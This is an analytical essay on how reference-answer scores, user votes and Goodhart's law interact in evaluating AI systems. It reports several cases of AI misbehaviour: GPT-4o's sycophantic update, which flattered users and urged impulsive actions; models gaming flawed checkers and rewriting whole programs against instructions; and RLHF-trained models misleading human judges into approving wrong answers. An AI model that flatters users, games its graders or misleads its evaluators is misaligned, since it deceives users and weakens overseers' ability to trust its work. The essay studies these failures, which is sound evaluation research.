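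That doesn't make people insincere, because the researchers measured those signs from the text alone, which can't show whether a statement is true. They also found that people who gave a quality high priority favoured models that other participants had perceived as strong on it. So people may well reward the accuracy they perceive, which differs from the accuracy a reference-answer check measures.

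Testing whether people would knowingly choose a falsehood requires telling them that it is false. *Fool Me, Fool Me* (Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria, 2024) reports four experiments that did this with paid online workers and ChatGPT responses. In two of them, participants chose between versions of the same response with and without markings that showed which sentences were true and which were false. In the other two, which concerned recent events that ChatGPT didn't know about, they chose between a reply that admitted this and one that the instructions said gave false information. In one experiment of each kind, participants also had to judge afterwards whether a sentence in their chosen response was true, and waited 30 seconds if they got it wrong.

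| Choice | Question afterwards | Chose the less truthful option |
|---|---|---|
| Marked or unmarked response | No | 223 of 370 (60%) |
| Marked or unmarked response | Yes | 192 of 375 (51%) |
| Admission of ignorance or falsehood | No | 247 of 355 (70%) |
| Admission of ignorance or falsehood | Yes | 273 of 400 (68%) |

Confusion doesn't explain the 273 choices of the falsehood, because 85% of the people who made them then correctly answered the question about their chosen response. The 400 choices came from only 80 people, who each chose five times, but even if each person counted once, a 68% majority would be more than three standard errors from an even split. It is unclear why participants with a bachelor's degree chose the falsehood 76% of the time and the others about 15% of the time, though there were only about eleven people in the second group.

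The marked responses are the clearest evidence that people will knowingly give up information about truth for something else. The two versions had the same content, and the marked one was strictly more informative, yet most participants preferred the unmarked version, which they called neater. That majority almost disappeared when participants knew that a question would follow. Votes on a test site, where nothing follows, may therefore understate how much people value accuracy when they have to use the answer.

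The choice between an admission of ignorance and a false answer is harder to interpret, because the admission gives the user no information. Participants may have valued confidence more than truth, or picked the only reply that looked like an answer. Several commented that an admission of ignorance increased their trust in ChatGPT. Including an honest reply that was also useful, such as one directing users to the latest news, would have made the choice easier to interpret.

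A similar pattern appears with more recent models. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro write both a true and a deliberately false answer to each of 36 questions. In February 2026, 599 people each rated 18 responses, and most groups also saw some refusals. People were most satisfied with true answers, then false ones, then refusals. The published figures imply averages of roughly 3.8, 3.0 and 1.4 on a five-point scale.

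The researchers stress that people preferred false answers to refusals even though they recognized the false ones as less accurate. On average, though, participants were unsure about the false answers. The same kind of calculation puts their perceived accuracy at about 3.1 out of 5, just above the middle of the scale, compared with about 3.9 for true answers. Someone who prefers a doubtful answer to no answer isn't choosing a known falsehood, and may be acting sensibly if they can check it. People who disliked uncertainty more also distinguished less sharply between true and false answers.

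Explaining refusals helped a little when they were rare. Adding that the system had found too little information, or conflicting information, raised satisfaction with refusals from 1.23 to 1.91, still far below the rating for false answers. When refusals were twice as common, the same explanations made no significant difference.

The experiment also put refusals at a disadvantage, because the refusing systems withheld as many true answers as false ones. Participants were right not to consider these systems' other answers more accurate. Users might come to trust a system more if it refused mainly when it would otherwise have been wrong, but they would be unlikely to notice this pattern from 18 answers to questions someone else chose.

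Some users say they would accept errors in exchange for something else. *Personality over Precision* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2025) reports a survey in which 173 people rated how far they agreed that they would prefer ChatGPT to Google because it was easier to use, "despite incorrect or misleading information". Agreement averaged 3.54 out of 5 among those who used both every day and 2.38 among those who used only Google every day. The daily ChatGPT users were also more willing to accept errors for a human-like or conversational manner. The survey measured attitudes rather than choices, and the question didn't say how many errors to expect. People who mind errors most may also have avoided using ChatGPT daily, which would produce the same gap even if using it doesn't change anyone's attitude to errors.

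### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update on April 28.

Before the release, OpenAI had run its usual automated tests, which it describes as a proxy for how useful a model is to its users. It had also tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no test in the release process measured flattery. OpenAI went ahead because of the positive signals from users. The automated scores and the users' preferences agreed, but neither revealed the problem. Agreement between the two measures is therefore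 only weak evidence that a model is free of a fault that neither is designed to catch.

OpenAI suspects that one cause of GPT‑4o's sycophancy was a new training signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down, which can favour agreeable replies. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the episode, says that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Praise that pleases someone once may annoy them by the tenth conversation, and a vote between two answers captures only the initial reaction.

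It is unclear which explanation fits the users who liked the update. A user might click thumbs up on hollow praise for a bad business plan because they believe it, and so have missed an error, or because they enjoy it despite seeing through it. OpenAI gave no figures from the user test and didn't report asking people whether they believed the model's answers. A conventional reference-answer check would have been little help either, because there is no reference answer for whether a stranger's plan is good.

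### What should a score aim for?

One position is that preference is the goal and correctness is only one part of it. Only users know what they meant by a request, so Miroyan and colleagues treat the winning answer on Search Arena as the one that suited the user better, not as the correct one. Many requests have no correct answer. Most of the 50 conversations in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* were about matters such as recommendations, feelings or moral questions. Fradkin and colleagues also found that votes reflect large differences in accuracy.

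A user's vote may not express a real preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people asked for feedback often have no settled opinion and make one up on the spot. When the researchers removed highly inconsistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that when researchers swapped annotators' stated preferences, the annotators did not notice.

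Defenders of preference can reply that inconsistent votes mostly cancel out when there are thousands of them, and that votes contain real information. In the PRISM data, for instance, Chen and colleagues found that people who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ratings. This is a fair answer to random noise, but if nearly everyone overlooks the same false claim, collecting more votes only makes the wrong result look more certain.

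Others would require a system to be accurate enough before user preference counted at all. OpenAI moved in this direction after withdrawing the update, by promising to treat problems such as hallucination and deception as grounds for blocking a release, even if tests with users looked good. The case for this requirement is strongest when a wrong answer can hurt people other than those who rated it. Kabir and colleagues warn that faulty programming answers can end up in software that many people depend on.

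A correctness constraint requires somebody to decide what is correct, and reference answers can be wrong or out of date. A strict constraint also encourages refusals, and a user who gets one can go to a less careful chatbot. A supporter might therefore limit the constraint to serious errors on settled questions and allow a partial answer with a clear warning instead of a refusal. That narrower constraint is easier to defend, but it would have caught little of GPT-4o's flattery, because much of it was not a factual claim.

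The remaining position is that a score should predict informed preference, or what users would choose if they knew which answer was wrong. By this standard, a user can knowingly accept a small mistake for a clearer explanation, but an overlooked mistake doesn't count as something the user wanted. Informed preference also fits the evidence better than raw preference. The programmers in the 2023 study said they chose mainly for correctness, so their votes for wrong answers probably don't mean they wanted wrong code.

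Critics can object that nobody can observe what a person would choose under different conditions, and that "informed" could come to mean "agrees with the researcher". In one conversation in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, a user asked about the safety of COVID vaccines and regarded the correct replies as propaganda. It is unclear how much evidence that user would need to see before their choice counted as informed.

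The best reply is to decide in advance what information the user will see, such as a sourced list of the errors in each answer, and to accept whatever the user then chooses. Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues did something close to this, and most participants still picked the falsehood, so the method doesn't guarantee that users will choose the true answer. The vaccine user might read the list and still prefer a false answer. A developer who then refused to provide one would need a constraint to justify the refusal, because the user's informed preference would be for the false answer. Informed preference is therefore a better target than raw votes for ordinary requests, but it can't replace a constraint where errors are dangerous.

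### How to measure informed preference

A suitable experiment would use questions that people actually want answered, each with one answer that contains an error and one that doesn't. Experts who haven't seen any votes would list the errors beforehand. The experimenter would then assign users at random to three groups:

1. The uninformed group chooses between the two answers as users normally do.
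2. The informed group makes the same choice after reading the list of errors.
3. The helped group also reads the list, but its truthful answer includes practical help that the original lacked, such as where to find a missing fact.

If *v*₀, *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the shares of these groups that choose the wrong answer, then

$$v_0=\underbrace{(v_0-v_1)}_{\text{missed the error}}+\underbrace{(v_1-v_2)}_{\text{truth did not help}}+\underbrace{v_2}_{\text{valued something else}}$$

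Suppose the shares are 40%, 25% and 10%. Of the 40 points, 15 come from errors that users missed, 15 from truthful answers that didn't help, and 10 from users who wanted something else, such as a friendlier tone. These are net effects, since some users might switch in the opposite direction. The experimenter would need about 350 people in each group, each voting once, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 40% to 30%.

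Asking separate groups is better than asking the same people twice, because people may stick to their first choice to seem consistent. The uninformed group should also read a note of similar length that doesn't mention the errors, so the groups differ only in what they learn. A harder problem is that people who know which answer is wrong may choose the other one because they think they ought to. Giving the choice real consequences would reduce this, for instance by letting people keep only the answer they chose and having them use it for a task that matters to them.

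Another approach is to let people find out for themselves. In Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, a shopper needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and can learn about three options only by asking a chatbot that has the full details. The shopper buys one or none and rates the chatbot from 1 to 5, either straight away or after finding out whether the product has the feature. The researchers also score the result directly. Buying nothing scores 0, a product without the feature scores −1, and a suitable product scores

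$$U=\frac{\text{lowest price of a suitable product}}{\text{price paid}}$$

Liang and colleagues used an LLM as the shopper in most of their tests and also ran an online study with people. The average rating of a chatbot trained to earn high immediate ratings fell from 3.74 to 2.65 once raters knew the outcome. The raters had initially favored answers that they would not have wanted if they had known the facts.

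Outcomes are a good guide to the quality of the answer here because the chatbot had information on whether the television had 8K resolution. The outcomes of medical or financial advice also depend on luck, so someone may regret sound advice that turned out badly or praise reckless advice that turned out well. For such questions, an experimenter would have to tell people what was wrong with the answer, as well as what happened to those who followed it.

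## Does the link survive when developers optimise for the score?

Schaeffer, Ni and their colleagues found their correlations among existing systems, where greater overall ability probably raised both the score and users' ratings. A developer who optimises for the score can raise it in ways that make no difference to users, or that annoy them, and the correlation may then weaken or reverse.

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down when people try to use them for control. People usually shorten this observation, known as Goodhart's law, to "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, lists four mechanisms behind it. In the regressional mechanism, the score is an imperfect guide, so some of the highest scorers were just lucky. In the extremal mechanism, optimisation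 produces systems unlike any that researchers had compared. In the causal mechanism, another factor raises both the score and the goal, so raising the score alone leaves the goal unchanged. In the adversarial mechanism, somebody games the score.

### Markers and patients

Medical researchers have the same problem with surrogate endpoints, markers they measure in place of an outcome that takes longer to observe. *Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases* repeats the field's maxim that "correlation does not make a surrogate" and recounts two examples. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, drugs given after a heart attack made irregular heartbeats much rarer but increased sudden deaths. Fluoride increased bone density in people with osteoporosis, but they had more fractures.

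The guidelines in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* therefore call for evidence both that patients with a better marker have better outcomes and that a treatment's effect on the marker predicts its effect on the outcome. Breast cancer patients whose tumours disappear after drug treatment live longer. But *Timing and extent of response in colorectal cancer* cites a comparison of randomised trials in which treatments' effects on this marker accounted for only 9% of their effects on long-term prognosis. *Implications of Oncology Trial Design and Uncertainties in Efficacy-Safety Data* describes 36 cancer drugs that US regulators approved based on surrogate endpoints. After a median of 4.4 years, five had been shown to improve survival, 18 had failed to improve it, and the effect of the other 13 was still unknown.

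Comparisons of finished AI systems are observational, so they can't establish whether raising a score helps users. To learn that, researchers have to train a model in a new way, measure the change in both its score and users' preferences, and repeat this for many kinds of training. The studies below each cover only a few kinds, and most use an LLM judge in place of users.

### Choosing the top scorer

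A developer who builds many variants and keeps the one with the highest score is already optimising for it. Suppose ordinary variants of a chatbot win an average of 50% of user votes against the current product, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and a word-recall check ranks these variants perfectly. But one variant in a hundred lists every plausible answer to each question. It scores five standard deviations above the ordinary variants' average and wins only 46% of votes. Across all variants, the score still correlates with votes at about 0.79.

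If the team tries *N* variants, the top scorer's average share of the votes is

$$0.99^N(50+2c_N)+(1-0.99^N)\times 46$$

Here *c*ₙ is how far the best of *N* ordinary variants lies above the average, in standard deviations (1.54 for ten variants and 2.51 for a hundred).

| Variants tried | Chance that the top scorer lists every answer | Top scorer's average share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 50.0% |
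| 10 | 10% | 52.4% |
| 100 | 63% | 49.3% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 46.0% |

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimisation becomes useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Under the strong form, choosing the highest-scoring of ten variants could help users, while choosing the highest-scoring of a hundred could serve them worse than picking one at random.

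How quickly the trouble starts depends on how common very large errors are. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if a score's errors follow a normal distribution, its link with the goal fades only slowly as selection gets stricter. If extreme errors are more common than that, the link can turn negative. For such errors the paper gives a rough limit on how small a top share α a developer can safely select, given the correlation ρ between score and goal:

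$$\alpha\approx\sqrt{\frac{1}{\rho^2}-1}$$

Under this rule, a correlation of 0.99 is high enough to choose safely from the top 14%, but choosing safely from the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. MixEval-Hard's correlation of 0.96 would be high enough only for the top 29%. The rule is too pessimistic when a score's worst errors are mild, but a developer may not know how bad those errors are until one of them determines which candidate wins.

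### Leaked test questions

Developers train models on web text, which may include the test's questions and answers. If a model has memorized the answers to a fifth of the questions and can answer 70% of the rest, it scores 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7, or 76%. It would beat a model that scores 74% without having seen any of the questions, although its users would get fewer correct answers to new questions.

Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025, *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*) checked whether test questions had leaked to models by giving them part of a question. A model that can supply the rest has probably seen the question before. They treated results on leaked tests as a measure of memory, and gave trained and untrained models the same number of attempts and the same versions of each test. Several widely cited gains then shrank substantially or disappeared.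 Leakage explains only part of this, since some of the original comparisons had given the trained model more attempts. Tu and colleagues still consider the training effective for mathematics and code.

### Answers shaped to please the grader

A model can also learn what the grader fails to check. In an experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a language model has to replace each of six digits with a two-digit code, but the automated checker reads only the last code. An answer with only the last code correct earns the same reward as a perfect answer, so the model gets no extra reward for learning the rest of the task.

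Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, trained a model on number puzzles with a deliberately flawed checker, and the model exploited the flaw instead of solving the puzzles. They also trained a model to write stories, with an LLM judge choosing between each story and one by a person. The model's win rate rose, but its stories became less varied and less like human writing. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), training raised the score an LLM grader gave a model from 2.8 to 8.2, but the model's sentence lengths, paragraphs and use of semicolons became less like those of human writers. Adding simple rewards for these features moved them back, and the score stayed at 8.2.

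*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that training is robust to erroneous rewards. That is plausible for random errors, because a model can't learn to exploit grading errors that are unrelated to its answers. A grader that always skips the same part of an answer is more dangerous, because the model can learn to neglect that part.

### Training on matches with the reference

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards makes the reference-answer check itself the target. A common version works as follows:

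1. The model writes several answers to a question whose correct answer the developers know.
2. A program gives each answer a reward *r* of 1 if its final result matches the reference and 0 if it doesn't.
3. The program computes each answer's advantage, its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation.
4. It adjusts the model to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

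$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s_r}$$

If two of eight answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. A clear, correct solution gets the same 1.73 as a correct one that switches between English and Chinese. If all eight are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, even if some of the answers are badly written.

The best-known early example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained with rewards for correct answers and for following a simple format. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) reports that the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, and it was weak at writing and open questions. DeepSeek then developed R1 in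 several stages, testing each on AIME and on two sets of chat requests, with an LLM judge comparing the answers to the chat requests.

| Version | Main training | AIME | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Rewards for correct answers and format | 77.9 | 24.7 | 53.6 |
| Dev1 | Thousands of readable examples | 59.0 | 50.1 | 77.0 |
| Dev2 | Rewards for correct answers and consistent language | 74.0 | 55.8 | 73.2 |
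| Dev3 | Examples of reasoning, writing and other tasks | 78.1 | 62.1 | 75.6 |
| R1 | Rewards for correct answers and predicted human preference | 79.8 | 87.6 | 92.3 |

The step from Dev1 to Dev2 comes closest to isolating the effect of rewarding correct answers. The AIME score rose by 15 points, while one chat score rose by about 6 and the other fell by about 4. A team that used the mathematics gain to predict user satisfaction would have expected too large an improvement.

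In *R2IF*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had people rate a model's reasoning with and without such training. The model, a small Llama, turns requests into calls to other software, such as a weather service. One version earned a reward only if its call exactly matched the reference call and its response had the right format. Another also earned rewards for reasoning that helped a second model find the right call and that explained how it had chosen each value in the call. Eight people judged five tasks each.

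| Training | Correct calls | Comprehensibility | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of these rewards | 37.6% | 3.15 | 2.78 |
| Exact match only | 64.3% | 2.73 | 2.28 |
| Exact match and reasoning | 72.2% | 4.83 | 4.78 |

With so few raters, the drop in the second row could be due to chance, although the two other qualities they rated also fell. The much larger rise in the third row is harder to attribute to chance. The raters judged the reasoning, which many products hide, so the study doesn't show whether users would have preferred the results.

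Other studies using automated measures had similar results. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026), an LLM rated the reasoning of models trained only for correctness as slightly less legible, by 2.1 points, than that of the untrained models. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) cites a small model that completely stopped keeping to one language when it was rewarded only for accuracy. Adding a reward for consistent language fixed this without reducing accuracy.

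Readability can matter in the answer itself too. Damani and colleagues trained a model to repair faulty programs, rewarding it when the repaired program passed its tests. It learned to rewrite whole programs, despite instructions not to, which would leave a programmer with far more code to check. They also tried multiplying the reward by a second model's estimate of the probability that a person had written the repair. With this reward, accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, about as high as with the tests alone, and the edits stayed small. No programmers rated the repairs, so edit size is itself a proxy for their preferences.

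Rewarding only matches also discourages a model from admitting ignorance. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. On one set of factual questions, Tu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model, left 480 unattempted, while R1 left only 81. R1 was also more accurate on the questions both models attempted (34.6% against 27.5%), but its accuracy on the additional questions it attempted was modest. Users may not object, since people in Nahar and colleagues' experiment were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals. The score and users' satisfaction could then rise together while users believed more false answers.

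### When both measures improved

The final stage of R1's training raised its AlpacaEval score by 25 points without lowering its AIME score. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (Bhaskar, Ye and Chen, 2025) likewise reports that training on equal numbers of chat and mathematics requests improved performance on both. In *G3PO*, Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues (2026) improved on standard training methods by ranking answers first by correctness, then using a model of human preference to order those that were equally correct. This ranking can reward clarity without ever placing a pleasant wrong answer above a correct one.

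Even training on mathematics alone doesn't necessarily make a model worse at chat. Bhaskar and colleagues emphasize that models trained this way lag behind ordinary chat models. On WildBench, where an LLM scores responses to real user requests from −100 to 100, a Qwen model trained on mathematics scored 4.9, and its maker's own chat version scored 22.2. But the base model both started from scored about −66, so mathematics training came with a large improvement, perhaps mostly because the model learned to answer requests at all.

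In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) rewarded models for using the same words as a reference, as measured by BLEU, an old translation metric that counts matching runs of one to four words and penalizes answers that are too short. When BLEU was computed against five references written by LLMs, the higher-scoring answer was the one Arena voters preferred 74.2% of the time, compared with 65.1% for the longer answer.

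They then trained a Qwen model on 5,000 requests, many of them for help with writing, using BLEU as the reward. Its average score on four chat tests, all marked by an LLM judge, rose from 34.3 to 44.6. Using a model of human preference as the reward raised it to 45.9, and random rewards to only 35.3. Two of the researchers compared 120 pairs of answers without knowing which model wrote which. One rated the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good in 67.5% of pairs. The other did so in 52.5% and preferred the other model's answer in the rest. The BLEU-trained model's answers were also more factual on two of three test sets and about equally factual on the third.

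Optimising for BLEU probably worked because the references were complete answers to ordinary requests, so a model that imitated them also picked up their structure and level of detail. A model can't learn either from a reference that contains only "London, England". The training was brief, and longer training might have exposed more of BLEU's weaknesses. As a side effect, the model began 27% of its answers with "Certainly!", which did not appear in the references. The researchers removed such openings before comparing the answers, so the ratings don't show whether users would mind them.

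### Preference scores as targets

Replacing the reference-answer check with user votes doesn't avoid Goodhart's law. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, its announcement, reproduced by Willison, advertised a Chatbot Arena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick. According to *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, that version ranked second but was not the one people could download.

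Arena's operators said that Meta should have made it clearer that the Maverick model it submitted was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", in a statement quoted by Willison. They changed their policies and published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the model's answers as consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. The public version placed 32nd when Arena added it, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

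Voters may really have preferred the experimental version. The rating misled people mainly because it belonged to a different model from the one available. The gap between second and 32nd place also suggests how much a company can gain by tuning a model for conversation, though the two versions may have differed in other ways.

Choosing among many candidates inflates preference ratings too. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Arena had let some companies test several models privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. To see how much luck could contribute, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Each rating had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the best of 27 identical copies would be rated about 20 points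 too high on average.

Variants that really differ offer a larger gain, but the paper reports inconsistent figures from its simulation, giving about 100 points from ten variants in one place and 50 points from twenty in another. Part of that gain would be real, and users would benefit if the company released the winning variant. Singh and several colleagues disclose that they worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

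Singh and colleagues also trained three versions of a model on different amounts of Arena data. On Arena-Hard, which consists of requests from the site, the win rate against a Llama model rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the training examples. MMLU scores hardly changed (66.5% and 65.9%). They see a risk of overfitting, meaning that a model learns the peculiarities of a test instead of improving generally. Of the requests made on the site in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word the next month. But the model may also have learned what such users want, which MMLU doesn't measure. An LLM judged the answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether real users would have been happier.

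Human approval can also rise when answers haven't improved. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), people had a few minutes to judge whether a model's answers to reading questions and programming problems were correct. Training the model on human feedback made people more likely to approve its answers, including wrong ones, but didn't make the answers more accurate. The GPT-4o update that flattered its users may have been a similar failure in a finished product. In the experiment, the researchers could detect the problem because they knew the correct answers. A reference-answer check can therefore still expose a fault in a preference score when developers haven't optimised for that check.

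## How can a small amount of human feedback correct the score?

A team with a cheap reference-answer score and a limited supply of human ratings can use the ratings to decide how much each test question should count, to predict how satisfied users will be with a new system, or to correct a system's average score. The first two methods use ratings of other systems, so the team can apply them to a system that nobody has rated. Correcting an average requires ratings of the system itself, but it lets the team calculate a margin of error.

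### Reweighting the questions

An ordinary benchmark counts every question equally. MixEval's makers improved on this by choosing questions that resemble real requests, without looking at any votes. Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, kept the questions as they were and used preferences to learn a weight for each one:

1. For each existing model *i*, record its score *x* on every question *m*, such as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
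2. Give each question a weight *w*, so that the model's total is *sᵢ* = Σ *wₘxᵢₘ*.
3. For every pair in which people prefer model *i* to model *j*, compute a penalty that is small if *i* has the higher total and large if *j* does.
4. Adjust the weights until the sum of the penalties is as small as possible.
5. Use the final weights to add up the scores of new models.

The penalty for one pair is

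$$\log\left(1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}\right)$$

This penalty is the negative logarithm of the Bradley–Terry probability that *i* beats *j*, with the weighted totals as the models' strengths. Minimizing it therefore means choosing the weights that make the known preferences most likely. Suppose model X gets only the first of two questions right, model Y gets only the second, and people prefer Y. With weights of 1, the models tie and the penalty is log 2, or 0.69. Doubling the second question's weight lowers the penalty to 0.31.

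The researchers used the answers of 4,364 models to about 21,000 questions from five benchmarks. They had no human preferences for so many models, so they simulated them with reward models, which are trained to predict how highly people would rate an answer. Each reward model rated the answers to 541 further requests that test whether a model follows instructions. The researchers learned the weights from models with fewer than 70 billion parameters and tested them on larger ones. These are the Spearman correlations with the simulated preferences:

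| Quality and reward model | Equal weights | Best single task | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, ArmoRM | 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| Helpfulness, GPT2 | 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Honesty, ArmoRM | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Honesty, DPA | 0.19 | 0.49 | 0.66 |

With ArmoRM as the reward model, the share of model pairs ranked in the right order rose from 54% to 78%. With GPT2 as the reward model, reweighting 21,000 questions did hardly any better than picking the one task that agreed best with the preferences. Both are supposed to measure helpfulness, so the size of the gain depends heavily on which reward model stands in for users. Nobody has checked either result against real users of these large models.

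The method also needs a lot of data, around 1,000 models and 5,000 questions, whereas the Arena votes that Fradkin and colleagues analysed covered 105 models. Gutierrez and colleagues found that groups of 20 well-chosen models could be enough, but they identified those groups by checking how well the resulting weights worked on the test models. When they chose models by family and generation instead, it did not work.

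So many models are needed because, when a test has far more questions than there are models to learn from, many different sets of weights reproduce the known order perfectly, and most of them will do badly on a new model. Some weights can be negative, so that a model raises its total by getting a question wrong. This may be harmless when ranking finished systems, but training a model to raise such a total would teach it to make mistakes.

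Gutierrez and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark must already correlate somewhat with what users want, and that a team with a reliable preference ranking may not need a better benchmark. The method makes most sense for a company that has already collected preferences for many models and wants to estimate them quickly for new ones.

### Predicting satisfaction from scores on single questions

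Gan, Held and Yang (2026), in *Putting HUMANS first*, used real ratings, but of only seven models. They had 776 people each talk to a voice assistant for ten minutes, then rate their satisfaction from 1 to 6. The models' average scores on a benchmark of about 16,000 items correlated at 0.85 with these ratings. But OpenAI's GPT-4o-audio and Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni both scored 0.575 on the benchmark, while users rated them 4.98 and 4.21. Dissatisfied users complained most often about robotic speech, and many also found the answers stilted or too long.

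To predict the ratings better, the researchers used ridge regression. The predicted satisfaction with a model is a weighted sum of its item scores plus a constant:

$$\hat y=b+\sum_i w_i x_i$$

A computer chooses the weights that minimize

$$\sum_{\text{models}}(y-\hat y)^2+\alpha\sum_i w_i^2$$

The first sum is the prediction error. The second is a penalty that keeps the weights small. Without it, a formula fitted to six or seven models and a hundred items could match the ratings perfectly by giving huge weights to a few accidental patterns. The researchers chose α, the strength of the penalty, by testing each value on models left out of the fitting.

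With 100 carefully selected items, the predictions reached a correlation of 0.978 with the ratings. This overstates their accuracy, because each correlation covered all seven models, including the six whose ratings were used to fit the formula. Gan and colleagues acknowledge this and report a fairer test in an appendix. They fitted the formula to five models, predicted which of the remaining two models users would rate higher, and repeated this for all 21 pairs.

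| Items used | Pairs in the right order, original score | Pairs in the right order, regression |
|---|---|---|
| 100 selected items | 82.8% | 88.3% |
| 100 random items | 83.0% | 75.7% |
| Full benchmark | 81.0% | 85.7% |

Regression predicted about one more pair out of 21 correctly on the selected items, but it made the predictions worse on random items. The researchers had selected the 100 items to cover different content, sounds and patterns of model performance, without using the human ratings. A random set contains more uninformative items, and the regression apparently gave weight to coincidences in them.

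Even a good formula of this kind predicts preferences only indirectly. If the benchmark has no item on robotic speech, the regression can only give more weight to items that the more natural-sounding models happen to get right. The formula would then predict a high rating for a new model that gets those items right but sounds robotic, and only human ratings of that model could reveal the mistake.

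### Correcting the average

Prediction-powered inference uses such ratings to correct the score directly. A team scores every answer automatically, has people rate a random sample, measures how far the automated score is off on that sample, and subtracts the error from the overall average. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the formula

$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}f(\tilde X_i)-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(f(X_i)-Y_i\bigr)$$

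Here *f* is the automated score, *Y* is the human rating, *N* is the number of unrated answers and *n* is the number of rated ones.

Suppose an automated score averages 0.80 over 10,000 answers. People rate another 400 answers, giving a 1 if the answer met their need and a 0 if it didn't. Their ratings average 0.62, while the automated score averages 0.81 on the same 400 answers. The automated score is therefore 0.19 too high on the rated answers, and the corrected mean is 0.80 − 0.19, or 0.61.

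The same sum can be written as 0.62 + (0.80 − 0.81), which shows that the estimate comes mostly from the human mean. The 10,000 automated scores are used only to show that the 400 rated answers were slightly better than usual, which lowers the estimate by one point, to 0.61.

They may not even make it more precise. The margin of error at 95% confidence is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{f-Y}}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2_f}{N}}$$

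where σ² is a variance. If the automated scores are also ones and zeros and have a correlation of 0.3 with the ratings, the margin is 5.2 percentage points. The 400 human ratings alone have a margin of 4.8 points. A weak score adds more noise than it removes.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this by giving the automated scores a weight, λ. With bars for averages, the estimate becomes

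$$\hat\theta_\lambda=\bar Y_n+\lambda\,(\bar f_N-\bar f_n)$$

A λ of 1 gives the full correction, and a λ of 0 ignores the automated scores. For an average, the best weight is

$$\lambda=\rho\,\frac{\sigma_Y}{\sigma_f}\cdot\frac{N}{N+n}$$

where ρ is the correlation between scores and ratings on single answers. The team can estimate all of these quantities from its data. If the score is useless, ρ is zero and the estimate falls back to the human mean. In the example, λ is 0.35, the estimate is 0.617 and the margin shrinks to 4.5 points.

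### How many ratings a score can save

With the best weight, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{\sigma_Y^2}{n}\left(1-\rho^2\,\frac{N}{N+n}\right)$$

When automated scores far outnumber human ratings, *N*/(*N* + *n*) is close to 1. The variance is then 1 − ρ² times what the human ratings alone would give, so the team can reach the same precision with 1 − ρ² times as many ratings.

| Correlation on single answers | Saving in ratings | Ratings needed to match 400 without the score |
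|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9% | 364 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 300 |
| 0.7 | 49% | 204 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 76 |

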